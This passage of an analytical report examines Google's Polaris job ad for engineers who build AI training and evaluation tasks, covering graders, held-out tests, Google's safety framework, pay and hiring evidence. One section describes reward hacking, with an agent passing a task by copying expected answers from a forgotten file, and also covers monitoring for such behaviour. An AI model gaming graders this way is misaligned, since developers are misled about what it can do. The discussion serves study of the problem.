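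Long tasks add a further problem because, in the basic version of the method, every step in an attempt shares the same advantage. If an agent works well for nine hours and breaks the refunds in the tenth, training steers it away from all ten hours of work. Good steps also appear in successful attempts, so running more attempts reduces the error but again adds to the cost.

### What task builders want

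People who build training environments describe similar constraints. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 of them, nine in calls and nine by text or email, for a newsletter that Epoch AI published around the start of 2026. The interviewees worked at startups that sell environments, at the leading AI developers and at newer laboratories. Those at the startups have a reason to overstate demand. All the interviewees are anonymous, and the newsletter doesn't report how many agreed with most of its findings. The interviews are good evidence of how the trade works, but weaker evidence of how common any one practice is.

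The interviewees said environments were used for reinforcement learning, benchmarking and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate successful attempts. Reinforcement learning was the main use. An employee of one startup estimated that the company received 10 to 20 times as many requests for training environments as for benchmarks. Fine-tuning needs only one good attempt at a task, so it suits tasks where good attempts are easy to collect but a reliable grader is hard to build. A founder thought developers trailing the leaders favoured fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run. "Training data" in the Polaris listing could refer to material for reinforcement learning or fine-tuning.

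Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no attempt passes may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model may become able to do the hardest ones as training goes on. A task might be dropped once its pass rate reaches around 70%. By the calculation above, such a task would still produce mixed results nearly every time, so it is probably dropped because the model would learn more from the same computing power spent on a harder task.

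Their first concern was building a grader that models can't fool, which one founder said took "many many iterations." This remained a priority even though models had become less likely to cheat. The next difficulty was producing more tasks without lowering their quality. Managers had to motivate contractors and check that they weren't using a language model to do the work. One laboratory researcher complained of buggy imitation websites, built hastily with AI, that were useless for training.

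One founder had also seen coding tasks move from simple test suites towards imitations of an engineer's workplace, with an issue tracker and a code editor. A researcher raised the familiar problem that tests can't tell a well-designed solution from a clumsy one.

### What a faulty grader teaches

Suppose an agent calculates the fee correctly in one of eight attempts at the late-fee task. In another, it finds the expected answers in a file the tester forgot to remove and returns them. The other six attempts fail. Both passes get +1.73, so the training software can't tell from the scores that one of them was reward hacking. If copying the answers is easier than doing the work, it will succeed more often, and each round of training will make it more common. Once six of the eight attempts copy the answers, if the other two are honest and fail, each gets −1.73.

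An unfair test penalizes correct work. The agent that calculated the fee correctly but named its function `overdue_charge` gets a negative advantage, so training pushes the model away from a sound solution.

Mowshowitz thinks vulnerable training environments are the easiest way to reinforce misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer didn't intend. According to the Argon safety report, which he quotes, Google has systems that monitor for bad behaviour, and it uses their alerts to help find and fix vulnerable environments. It avoids training the model directly against these monitors so that the model's written reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour.

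### Would better tasks speed up progress?

Long before he joined Google, Besiroglu argued that these environments were important. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) asked why engineers had to supervise models closely even though the models beat most engineers at narrow coding tasks. They attributed this to a lack of suitable data. Internet text had been enough to teach models language but not how to be dependable at long jobs, they argued, much as all the text available in 1980 would have been far too little to train GPT-4.

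Erdil and colleagues planned to train models in two stages. Models would first learn from records of professionals at work, so that they could succeed at some tasks before reinforcement learning in realistic environments began. Under the GRPO formula, a model that always fails gets no training signal. Erdil and colleagues thought models trained with reinforcement learning did well only on narrow tasks because the environments were too few and too simple. Many had no internet access, and most did not support several agents working together. The graders could check a change against existing tests, but they could hardly judge how an agent handled a customer who didn't know exactly what to ask for, or whether its early decisions would cause trouble later.

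Mechanize sold environments, so it stood to gain if AI developers accepted the argument. The diagnosis still fits much of the evidence on graders, including the many patches that passed SWE-bench's tests but maintainers would have rejected. The essay's prediction that richer environments would produce general ability is less clearly right.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that better environments would matter but doubted that they would cause a sudden jump, because he thought the existing trend already included them. He argued that AI has advanced steadily because developers keep finding large improvements, each of which looks to them as though it should break the trend. He expected that better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that progress would slow without further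 improvements of that kind.

One counterargument is that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would come out of other work that was nearly as productive. Another counterargument is that AI will soon build its own environments. Greenblatt expected AI's help to grow gradually, with no sudden takeoff. A commenter objected that this kind of reasoning is unreliable when companies are short of people and ways to test ideas, since they may leave good opportunities unused for some time.

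Greenblatt extrapolated that within three years, models would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. For that to happen, GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes would have to double roughly every six months, reaching nearly 5 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, with a range of about 5 to 66. Progress seems to have been faster than he extrapolated, but the measurements are too imprecise to be sure. They also don't show how much of the progress came from better environments rather than more computing power or better training methods.

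Both arguments give a developer reason to pay for good tasks. Such tasks could give models abilities they lack if Mechanize is right, and a developer needs them to avoid falling behind if Greenblatt is right.

### Keeping the test separate

A task stops being a good test once a developer has trained a model on it. A higher score could then mean that the model learned a useful skill, memorised the solution or picked up a quirk of the grader. Developers therefore need held-out tasks, which they keep out of training. They can later move a test task into the training set, but then can't use it to measure the trained model.

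Keeping individual test tasks out of training may not be enough. If the agent trains on the invoice download and is tested on the late-fee task, it has already learned where the company keeps its billing code and how its engineers write tests. Keeping the whole codebase out of training prevents that. A stricter test keeps out a whole kind of work, for example by training the agent on business software and testing it on compilers. That would be a fairer check of whether rich environments produce the general ability that Erdil and colleagues hoped for.

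A test can influence a model even when no one trains the model on it. According to RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, benchmark scores guide every training decision covered in the course, including the mix of data and which version to release. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a 60% chance of solving any task, and tries each version once on 65 tasks. The best version will score about 71% on average, purely by luck, but would score about 60% on a fresh set of tasks. A careful developer therefore uses one set of tasks to choose between versions and another for the final measurement.

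Separating the teams that write test and training tasks also helps, because an engineer who has read the test tasks may unintentionally write training tasks that resemble them. But people who know where the model fails are well placed to write training tasks that address those failures, and complete separation would prevent them from doing so. Datacurve has a similar reason to do both jobs, since it needs to find out whether the training data it sells improves models, according to AI Engineer's (2026) account of Shi's talk. The Polaris listing assigns both jobs to the same engineers, which makes it more important to keep some test tasks from them. For instance, an engineer could write training tasks for one group of codebases while a colleague tests the model on another.

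The quoted parts of the job description and the testing rules in Google's Frontier Safety Framework don't explain how Google keeps training data separate from its tests of coding agents. Neither mentions held-out tasks or separate teams.

### Coding ability as a safety question

AI research consists largely of writing and running software, so a model that does this well could help build later models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats that as a risk, because faster progress could leave society less able to manage AI. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, sets two "critical capability levels" for AI research, which are thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions.

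| Threshold | When a model reaches it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level 1 | Its use has sped up AI development so much that AI progress is substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
| Automation level 1 | It can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost | Level 4 |

The security levels are meant to protect the model's weights from theft and tampering, and follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4.

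Neither threshold is a benchmark score. The first depends on what has happened to AI progress, and Google gives no figure for "substantially". The second depends on what the model can do, but "any team" could mean one team or every team. An excellent score on MirrorCode would not establish that a model had reached either threshold, since researchers also choose what to investigate and work out why a training run failed.

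Coding results can still affect Google's safety decisions at several points. Before first releasing a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each capability threshold. It also sets alert levels intended to give warning before a model reaches a threshold. For later versions of the model, results on general benchmarks help Google decide whether to run another full assessment, so a large jump in coding could prompt one. If a model reaches a threshold for AI research, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is under control. Google does not require these deployment precautions before developing the model further.

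None of the sources found for this report links Polaris to this framework, and the framework doesn't appear in NDTV's account of the job description. Tests on long software projects would provide evidence relevant to both thresholds, but Google may leave that work to other teams.

A test score that is too high is the main danger in marketing, but one that is too low may be worse in a safety assessment because it can make a capable model look safe. The unfair hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified would have made scores too low, while reward hacking and training on the test would make them too high.

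### Google's assessment of Argon

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while humans remained involved.

The Russian technology site iXBT reports some of the evidence in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but engineers fully delegated only 11.9% of pull requests to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. Argon solved about half of an internal DeepMind test. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of how much of the job AI can do alone.

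Google also tracks Gemini's progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, about 30% faster than the earlier 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence against acceleration because about six months of data could easily miss a real change. Argon was above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

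Google's leaders have made stronger claims. Around the time of the report, Brin said the company was getting onto a path of recursive self-improvement, in which models help build better models, according to iXBT. On 30 November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that advances in self-improvement had sped up development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Mint does not report how much faster development has become.

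These statements don't necessarily contradict the report. Google had released three more models by late November, and AI can help with research without speeding it up "substantially". Executives also have commercial reasons to make the help sound impressive. But the acceleration threshold concerns the kind of change Kavukcuoglu described, so it matters how large he thinks the change is.

### Should Google measure itself?

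Google argues that its own rate of progress in AI research is useful evidence, partly because it doesn't expect other groups to put in significantly more effort than it does. When it assesses the danger of a cyberattack, by contrast, it has to allow for attackers who put more effort into getting results from a model than its testers did. Outsiders would struggle to reproduce the evidence on AI research without the company's code, staff and records of what agents did.

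The objection is that Google has a stake in the answer, because it wants to release its models and use them to build new ones, while reaching a threshold would bring extra security and delay. "Substantially" is not defined by a number, which leaves room for judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomed several changes but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

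Google's record on disclosure is mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised for major models. For Argon, it published 217 pages, including sections on independent outside testing for biological, cyber and manipulation risks. The part on AI research describes the threat and gives Google's own two findings, but has no separate section on outside testing.

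Mowshowitz argues that broad assessments of this kind work when a company has a strong safety culture and fail completely when it only wants to appear safe. He thinks the leading laboratories have made reasonable decisions so far, but notes that none will commit in advance. An outside evaluator with access to Google's held-out coding tasks and its records of delegated work could check the conclusion without making the tasks public. Google allows for outside involvement where it is "required or appropriate", which leaves much of the choice to the company.

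## What the $550,000 to $1.1 million consists of

Most of the advertised pay is probably in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A Polaris engineer at the bottom of the range might receive about $200,000 a year in cash and $350,000 in shares, and one at the top about $290,000 in cash and $810,000 in shares. Google has not published the breakdown, and press accounts of the Polaris ad leave out its salary range, so these estimates are based on a similar job that Google DeepMind advertised in September 2026.

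### Salary, bonus and shares

The September job is the research engineer post mentioned earlier, with a base salary of $174,000 to $252,000. Google DeepMind also set a 15% bonus target. A bonus target is the yearly bonus an employee can expect if things go as planned, as a percentage of salary, so the actual bonus may be higher or lower. If Polaris has the same salary range and bonus target, equity makes up the rest of Besiroglu's figures:

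$550,000 − ($174,000 × 1.15) = $349,900

$1,100,000 − ($252,000 × 1.15) = $810,200

That is 64% of the lower total and 74% of the upper one. The calculation assumes that the engineer with the lowest salary also gets the fewest shares, which is likely but not certain.

Alphabet grants the shares as GSUs, or Google stock units, each a promise of one share. The employee receives the shares in instalments, usually over several years, as the units "vest". Suppose Alphabet grants a new engineer $1.4 million in units when a share costs $200. That is 7,000 units, and if they vest equally over four years, the engineer gets 1,750 a year. A year's units are worth $437,500 if the share price has risen to $250 when they vest, and $262,500 if it has fallen to $150. With $200,000 in cash, the engineer would earn about $638,000 that year in the first case and $463,000 in the second.

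Smaller changes in the share price also affect pay. Google's shares fell about 4% in August 2026, according to The Next Web, on the news that Hassabis was stepping back from running DeepMind and that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start a company. A fall of that size would reduce the value of a year's shares by $14,000 at the bottom of the Polaris range and about $32,000 at the top.

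The vesting schedule can change yearly pay even if the share price stays the same. If 40% of the same $1.4 million vested in the first year, then 30%, 20% and 10%, the engineer would earn about $760,000 in the first year and $340,000 in the fourth, unless Alphabet made further grants. The September listing doesn't include a vesting schedule, and it is unclear whether Besiroglu's range refers to the first year or to an average over the whole grant, so an applicant may want to ask.

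Google warns in the September listing that GSU grants are discretionary and not guaranteed, and that each one needs approval from Alphabet's board or its delegate. The recruit's share agreement is with Alphabet, not Google. A range in a post on X is therefore a guide to what Google might offer, while the grant agreement sets the actual terms of the share award.

### The figure Besiroglu told readers to ignore

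Besiroglu told a reader that the ad's numbers were accurate but left out equity, according to The Free Press Journal. That fits Google's usual practice. Google notes in a May listing, *Staff Software Engineer, Gemini Evals, GenAI, DeepMind* (2026), that the pay in its US ads covers only base salary, not bonus, equity or benefits. Some later ads also give a bonus target but still mention equity without an amount.

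An ad of this kind can be accurate and still give an applicant little idea of total pay. Google is also advertising for an *Editorial Lead, AI Marketing* to shape the company's stories about AI, with a base salary of $171,000 to $247,000 and a 20% bonus target. The salary is almost the same as the research engineer's, and the bonus target is higher. If Google pays the engineer much more, the difference must be in the shares, and neither ad gives their value.

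The reader who wanted Google to correct the listing had a reasonable complaint, even if nothing in the listing was false, because an applicant who saw only the listing might have expected less than half of what Besiroglu was offering. Google could have added an estimate of the equity, though it would have had to explain that the value depends on the share price.

### What California law requires

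Polaris's location isn't public, but Google based most of the comparable DeepMind jobs in Mountain View, California. California requires employers with 15 or more employees to include the pay scale in the job ad itself, not just link to it. The state's Labor Commissioner applies the rule to any job that someone might do in California, including remotely.

The state tightened its definition of a pay scale shortly before Polaris began recruiting. The amending bill, SB 642, became law on 8 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB642* (2025). Until 1 January 2026, a pay scale was the salary or hourly wage range the employer reasonably expected to pay for the position. It is now a "good faith estimate" of the range the employer reasonably expects to pay "upon hire", according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack, an online legal library.

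The words "upon hire" mean that a posted range should leave out pay that employees reach only later. If a company starts its engineers on $174,000 to $252,000 and pays up to $300,000 after a few years, the range in its ad should now stop at $252,000. Morgan Lewis' *California Amends Pay Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the "good faith" wording is meant to prevent employers from posting meaningless ranges just to comply.

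Employers don't have to include equity in job ads. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Equal Pay Act and Pay Transparency Law*, guidance dated 24 August 2026, explains that an ad need not include any compensation beyond the salary or hourly wage, though employers may add it to make their recruiting more competitive. If the Polaris ad gave an honest estimate of starting salary, Google was free to leave out the shares, even though they probably make up most of the pay.

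SB 642 also widened the definition of wages to include stock and stock options, but only for California's equal-pay law, according to another law firm's analysis, Orrick's *California Amends its Equal Pay and Pay Transparency Laws* (2025). On that reading, job ads still don't have to include stock or options. Orrick advised employers to watch for official guidance on the point, and the August document supports its reading.

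The equal-pay law could still matter to Polaris, because the top of its pay range is twice the bottom. If a woman and a man on the team did substantially similar work and Alphabet gave the man far more shares, she could bring a claim based on the shares alone. Google would then have to show that a legitimate factor, such as seniority, merit or experience, accounted for the whole difference. Officials advise employers to set their criteria in advance and, ideally, to choose ones they can measure objectively. Google may well have such criteria for Polaris, but it would have difficulty defending "smart", the word in Besiroglu's post, as a criterion without defining it more precisely.

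The penalties for a faulty ad are small. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer $100 to $10,000 per violation, and the maximum is less than a week's total pay at the bottom of the Polaris range. An employer pays no fine for a first violation if it shows that it has added the pay scale to all its open ads.

### Pay for similar work

The job with duties closest to Polaris's is Google DeepMind's *Code Research Engineer, Horizons*, which was open until the end of January 2026. It involved creating evaluations of Gemini's software engineering ability and running reinforcement learning experiments to improve it. Its base salary of $141,000 to $202,000 was the lowest of the comparable jobs. Google's *Research Engineer, Gemini Large Scale Pretraining, DeepMind* offers slightly more. The Gemini Evals job, which requires eight years of software development experience, and the agent data job described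 earlier both offer $207,000 to $300,000. Google's *Senior Software Engineer, DeepMind* (2026) has a narrower range, starting at $221,350.

These salaries can't be compared directly with Besiroglu's totals, but they can be used to test the equity estimate. The table shows how much equity Polaris would have to add to each salary range, assuming a 15% bonus.

| DeepMind job | Base salary | Equity needed to reach $550,000 | Equity needed to reach $1.1 million |
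|---|---|---|---|
| Code research engineer, Horizons | $141,000–$202,000 | $388,000 | $868,000 |
| Research engineer, pretraining | $147,000–$210,000 | $381,000 | $859,000 |
| Research engineer, Frontier AI | $174,000–$252,000 | $350,000 | $810,000 |
| Staff engineer, Gemini Evals or agent data | $207,000–$300,000 | $312,000 | $755,000 |
| Senior software engineer | $221,350–$253,000 | $295,000 | $809,000 |

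Whichever range applies, equity is at least 54% of the lower total and 69% of the upper one, so the main conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice of listing. The table can't show whether Polaris pays more than these other jobs, because they all include equity too and Google doesn't publish the amounts. A staff engineer on the Gemini Evals team might earn as much as someone on Polaris.

METR is a non-profit and the UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so neither has shares to give its staff. Their salaries are best compared with the $200,000 to $290,000 in cash that Polaris probably pays, with the Alphabet shares valued separately. OpenAI and Anthropic offer equity, so their advertised salaries are also only part of what they pay. It is unclear whether either company would pay an engineer who builds evaluations as much as Google does.

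The very large sums reported in the press were offered to a different group of people. The Information interviewed a researcher who had turned down an offer from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, when OpenAI was worth about $260 billion. The researcher described colleagues seeing offers of $25 million and recalled when $400,000 had seemed astonishing. Zuckerberg was pursuing senior researchers at OpenAI, so their offers are weak evidence of what an engineer who writes test tasks could earn. A salary of $1.1 million is much less than $25 million, but it is still a lot of money for a job that doesn't require a degree.

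### DeepMind's staff losses

Google had reason to offer generous pay in October, because DeepMind was finding it harder to keep staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic hired 22 for each departure in 2025, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

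DeepMind was therefore still growing. If two people joined for each one who left, it gained about 31 specialists in language models and related systems for every 19 it lost. Zeki reported a "net loss" of these specialists because they made up 19.2% of the people who left but only 15.6% of those who joined. Those percentages suggest that the specialists were becoming a smaller share of the staff, but their number would have fallen only if fewer than about 1.2 people had joined per departure. Zeki relied on public information, so it may have missed some people, and Google did not respond to Nolan's request for comment on the findings.

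Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures. Rivals such as Meta and Microsoft were offering a lot of cash, and people inside Google were frustrated about its place in the AI race. Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic were also attractive in August, when neither company had yet gone public. An early employee of a fast-growing private company can make far more from its shares than from those of a company as large as Alphabet. But Alphabet employees can usually sell their shares soon after they vest.

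A large grant also gives a recruit a reason to stay, since employees who leave generally forfeit unvested shares. It would matter less to the researchers who told Nolan they missed the open-ended science of DeepMind's earlier years. Polaris's promise of freedom to publish might appeal to them more. But the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. Papers that might expose a weakness in a product had become particularly hard to publish. Polaris exists largely to find Gemini's weaknesses, so its engineers' most interesting results could be the hardest to release. DeepMind said at the time it remained committed to publishing research.

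Google has not explained how it set the pay range, so the connection with these losses is an inference. It could also have matched the range to what Mechanize's engineers received when they moved, or to what it pays experienced engineers elsewhere in DeepMind.

### What one task would cost

The pay can also be compared with the work involved. According to The Next Web, which cited the news site RuntimeWire, one engineer at Mechanize spent about a week turning each task from an idea into a finished grader. Most of the effort went into making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat. The developers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks spent a similar amount of time on each, over 40 hours.

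A Polaris engineer who works 48 weeks a year and finishes one task a week would earn about $11,500 per task at the bottom of the range and $22,900 at the top, or about $4,200 to $6,000 counting only the estimated cash. The full cost per task would be higher, because Google also pays for benefits, computing power and the colleagues who review each task. Engineers will also spend time on research and new projects. Some long-horizon tasks may take much longer than a week, and one that took three weeks would cost $34,000 to $69,000 in pay.

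A Polaris task would cost at least five times as much as most tasks on the open market. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of those at $200 to $2,000. They said a task can cost $20,000, but this is rare and mostly for especially complex software engineering.

The comparison is a little unfair to Polaris, because a task built inside Google is exclusive by default, while a company that sells training tasks can sell the same one to several AI developers. Two founders told Barber and Denain that customers pay roughly four to five times more for exclusive use. If the usual prices are for shared tasks, which the interviews don't make clear, an exclusive task would cost up to $10,000, close to the $11,500 at the bottom of the Polaris range.

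The usual prices are also too low to cover a week of a skilled engineer's time. A seller that finished one task a week and sold it once for $2,000 would take in $96,000 a year, less than any of the DeepMind salaries above. Sellers at that price must be selling each task to several customers, spending less time on each one or using cheaper labour. Polaris's tasks are probably closer to the rare ones that sell for $20,000.

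### Do poor tasks waste computing power?

One argument for buying expensive tasks is that developers also pay to train models on them. Mechanize estimated that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain infer that a cheap, badly made task could waste that money. For example, a developer who saves $1,000 on a task with a broken grader could lose more than that in wasted computing power.

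The argument can be put as a formula:

cost per usable task = (price of a task + computing cost) / share of tasks that are usable

A $1,000 task costs $3,400 with Mechanize's $2,400 for computing included. If half of such tasks are usable, each usable one costs $6,800. If nine in ten $2,000 tasks are usable, each usable one costs about $4,900, so paying double for the task saves money. But an $11,500 task that always works costs $13,900 with computing, and the $1,000 tasks would be cheaper unless more than three-quarters of them were useless.

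Longer tasks change the result because each attempt needs more computing power. For the gotree toolkit, 64 attempts would cost about $16,000 at list prices, as calculated earlier. The table shows what share of $1,000 tasks would have to be usable to match Polaris's cost per usable task, assuming every Polaris task is usable.

| Computing cost per task | Compared with an $11,500 task | Compared with a $22,900 task |
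|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | 24% | 13% |
| $16,000 | 62% | 44% |

At the higher computing cost, $1,000 tasks are worse value than $11,500 ones if more than 38% of the cheaper tasks are faulty. OpenAI's engineers judged roughly one-third of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to be broken, which is not far below that threshold. Wasted computing can therefore come close to justifying the lower Polaris figure for long tasks, but it only weakly justifies it for short ones.

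The argument has other problems. Mechanize sold carefully made tasks, so it had an interest in making cheap ones look wasteful. Its estimate is at least about a year old, and the computing power developers spend on each task may have changed a great deal since then. A developer can limit the waste by trying a new task a few times before training on it, which would expose many of the graders that pass everything or fail everything. The table also assumes that expensive tasks are never faulty, though they can be.

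On the other hand, the formula counts a bad task as useless and leaves out any harm it does. A grader that rewards cheating can make a model worse, and a developer may have to spend far more than $2,400 to find and undo the damage.

High pay is easier to justify for evaluation tasks than for training tasks. A training task may be useful only until the model has learned it, while a good held-out task can help a developer choose between many versions of a model. A benchmark of 100 tasks would cost Google about $1.1 million to $2.3 million in Polaris pay. That is less than 1% of the $400 million that an analyst estimated for a large training run, so the benchmark would be worth the money if it improved Google's decisions about such runs even slightly.

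Google can afford the experiment. Ten engineers would cost $5.5 million to $11 million a year and could build as many as 480 tasks. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. They also give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's 2026 spending on computing power for research and development.

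But a good task may not require an engineer paid $1.1 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, a founder, said that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the difficult part is managing them and checking their work. Google might get equally good tasks by paying a few excellent reviewers very well and hiring lower-paid engineers to write most of the tasks. Building tasks in-house also lets Google avoid a supplier's profit margin and keep its training priorities secret, but it would get those benefits at any level of pay.

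## Who is being hired, and whether the criteria predict good work

According to NDTV, the Polaris listing requires only software experience, with no minimum number of years, and ease with AI coding tools. Google prefers candidates who have experience with contests and benchmark design and who learn quickly.

Besiroglu's summary was looser than the listing. A brilliant mathematician who had never worked on software might be "smart" enough for him but wouldn't meet the listing's requirements. His advice to ignore the listing concerned only its pay figure, so the software requirement presumably still stands.

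The lack of a degree requirement is a smaller change than the headlines suggested. Google already accepted applicants without degrees in its September ads for a research engineer and for an engineer working on agent data, which asked for a bachelor's degree "or equivalent practical experience". Polaris applicants don't have to persuade a recruiter that their experience is equivalent to a degree. The agent data ad also lists a master's degree or MBA as a preference, while NDTV's account of the Polaris listing mentions nothing similar. A degree might still affect pay, because the research engineer ad lists "relevant education or training" among the factors that determine it. It is unclear whether the Polaris ad includes the same sentence.

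### The argument over contests

Many readers liked the idea of hiring for problem-solving rather than credentials. One reader quoted by The Free Press Journal objected, arguing that the contests Google names as examples favour people who already knew such competitions existed. The reader called this disguised nepotism.

The complaint about access is fair, though "nepotism" is the wrong word for it, since nobody has suggested that Google is hiring its employees' friends or relatives. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the USA Mathematical Olympiad are for school pupils, so a talented 30-year-old who had never heard of them at 16 can't enter now. The Putnam mathematics contest is only for undergraduates, so a preference for it partly makes college a criterion again.

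Contest experience is only a preference, though, and the listing also counts hackathons, which adults can enter at any time. Google used the same criterion in an earlier ad for a job measuring the abilities of AI agents, *Software Engineer, AI System Hacker, GenAI, DeepMind*. It preferred people who had solved exceptionally complex problems, and gave "math/programming competitions or novel algorithms" as examples, so applicants could meet the preference without having entered a contest. Google could similarly broaden the Polaris preference to include, say, a substantial open-source project.

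A preference can also turn into a requirement if enough people apply. A recruiter with thousands of applications needs a quick way to narrow them down, and an Olympiad medal is much easier to spot than good judgement about graders. One applicant told NDTV's readers that they knew nobody would see their application.

The reader who wanted Google to correct the ad complained only about pay. But when an employee tells applicants to ignore one part of an ad, the applicants may reasonably wonder how seriously to take the rest.

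### How well employers can predict performance

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. Zero means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For many years the standard figures came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarized 85 years of research. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recalculated them and found that most were too high.

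Correlations are hard to picture, so the table also shows each revised figure as the chance that the higher-scoring of two candidates will do the job better. A coin toss would give 50%. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the validity.

| Hiring method | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Chance the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
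| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules. In a work sample test, each candidate does a piece of the job.

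Sackett and colleagues left out education because they had too little information about the old studies to re-evaluate the 1998 figure. Their work therefore gives Google no direct support for waiving the degree requirement and no reason to restore it.

The revised figure for work samples is lower because of newer studies. For experience, the old figure measured time in the current job, while the new one measures relevant experience before hiring, which employers can see on an application. The drop for ability tests comes mostly from a dispute over a statistical correction.

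If a company hires only people who do well on a test, its employees' scores will be bunched near the top, and the test will seem to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and correct for it by raising the correlation between scores and performance. In the old data on ability tests, the raw correlation was 0.28. Correcting for inconsistent ratings by supervisors raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

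Sackett and colleagues object that the last step assumes the wrong kind of study. In about 80% of validity studies, researchers test current employees, whom the employer chose on grounds other than the test. These employees' scores are usually almost as spread out as the applicants' would have been, so in most realistic cases the correction should be under 10%, rather than the 42% in the old calculation.

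Ones and Viswesvaran dispute this in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023), pointing out that scores can bunch for other reasons. Employers dismiss weak recruits during probation and promote excellent ones out of the job, and some of the best candidates turn down offers. Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* with data on about 38,000 people from a newer set of the same government studies. They used much the same method as the old analysis but estimated that applicants' scores were only 6% more spread out than employees' scores, compared with the old estimate of 50%. That seems a strong answer on the size of the correction, at least for those studies.

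Researchers still disagree about using cognitive ability tests in hiring. *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing for selection* (Woods and Patterson, 2024) urges employers to immediately give the tests less weight for graduate and professional jobs, and proposes eventually dropping them. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues including Ones and Viswesvaran, argues for continuing to use them.

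### Is "smart" a good criterion?

If Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) are right, "smart" is a weaker criterion than Besiroglu made it sound. Their paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, cites a newer analysis of studies from this century that found a validity of only 0.23 for ability tests. They also calculated that if an employer combined six common methods, giving the ability test no weight would lower validity only from 0.61 to 0.56, because the other methods pick up most of the same information.

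Ability probably matters more at Polaris than in the average job, because a recruit who has never tested an AI model would have a lot to learn. Sackett and colleagues note that ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people learn, though nobody has rechecked that finding since the dispute over corrections began. None of these studies included people who build benchmarks, and supervisors' ratings might not reflect what makes them valuable.

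The methods at the top of the table all measure something specific to the job. For Polaris, an obvious work sample would give applicants the late-fee task and its faulty test file and ask them to write a wrong solution that passes and a correct one that fails. Stronger candidates could then build a small task of their own while an agent tries to cheat the grader. Anyone who can program could attempt the exercise, whatever their education. Press accounts of the recruitment don't describe how Google will assess applicants, so Google may already be planning something like this.

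Even a good hiring method leaves a lot of room for error. The average correlation between structured interview scores and job performance is 0.42, but the middle 80% of estimates run from 0.18 to 0.66, partly because some employers design the interviews much more carefully than others.

Google's remark that it doesn't care about a candidate's "level" has more evidence behind it. Seniority isn't the same as years of experience, but the two usually go together, and years of experience have a correlation of only 0.07 with job performance. Choosing the more experienced of two candidates is therefore barely better than tossing a coin.

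### Do contest winners make good engineers?

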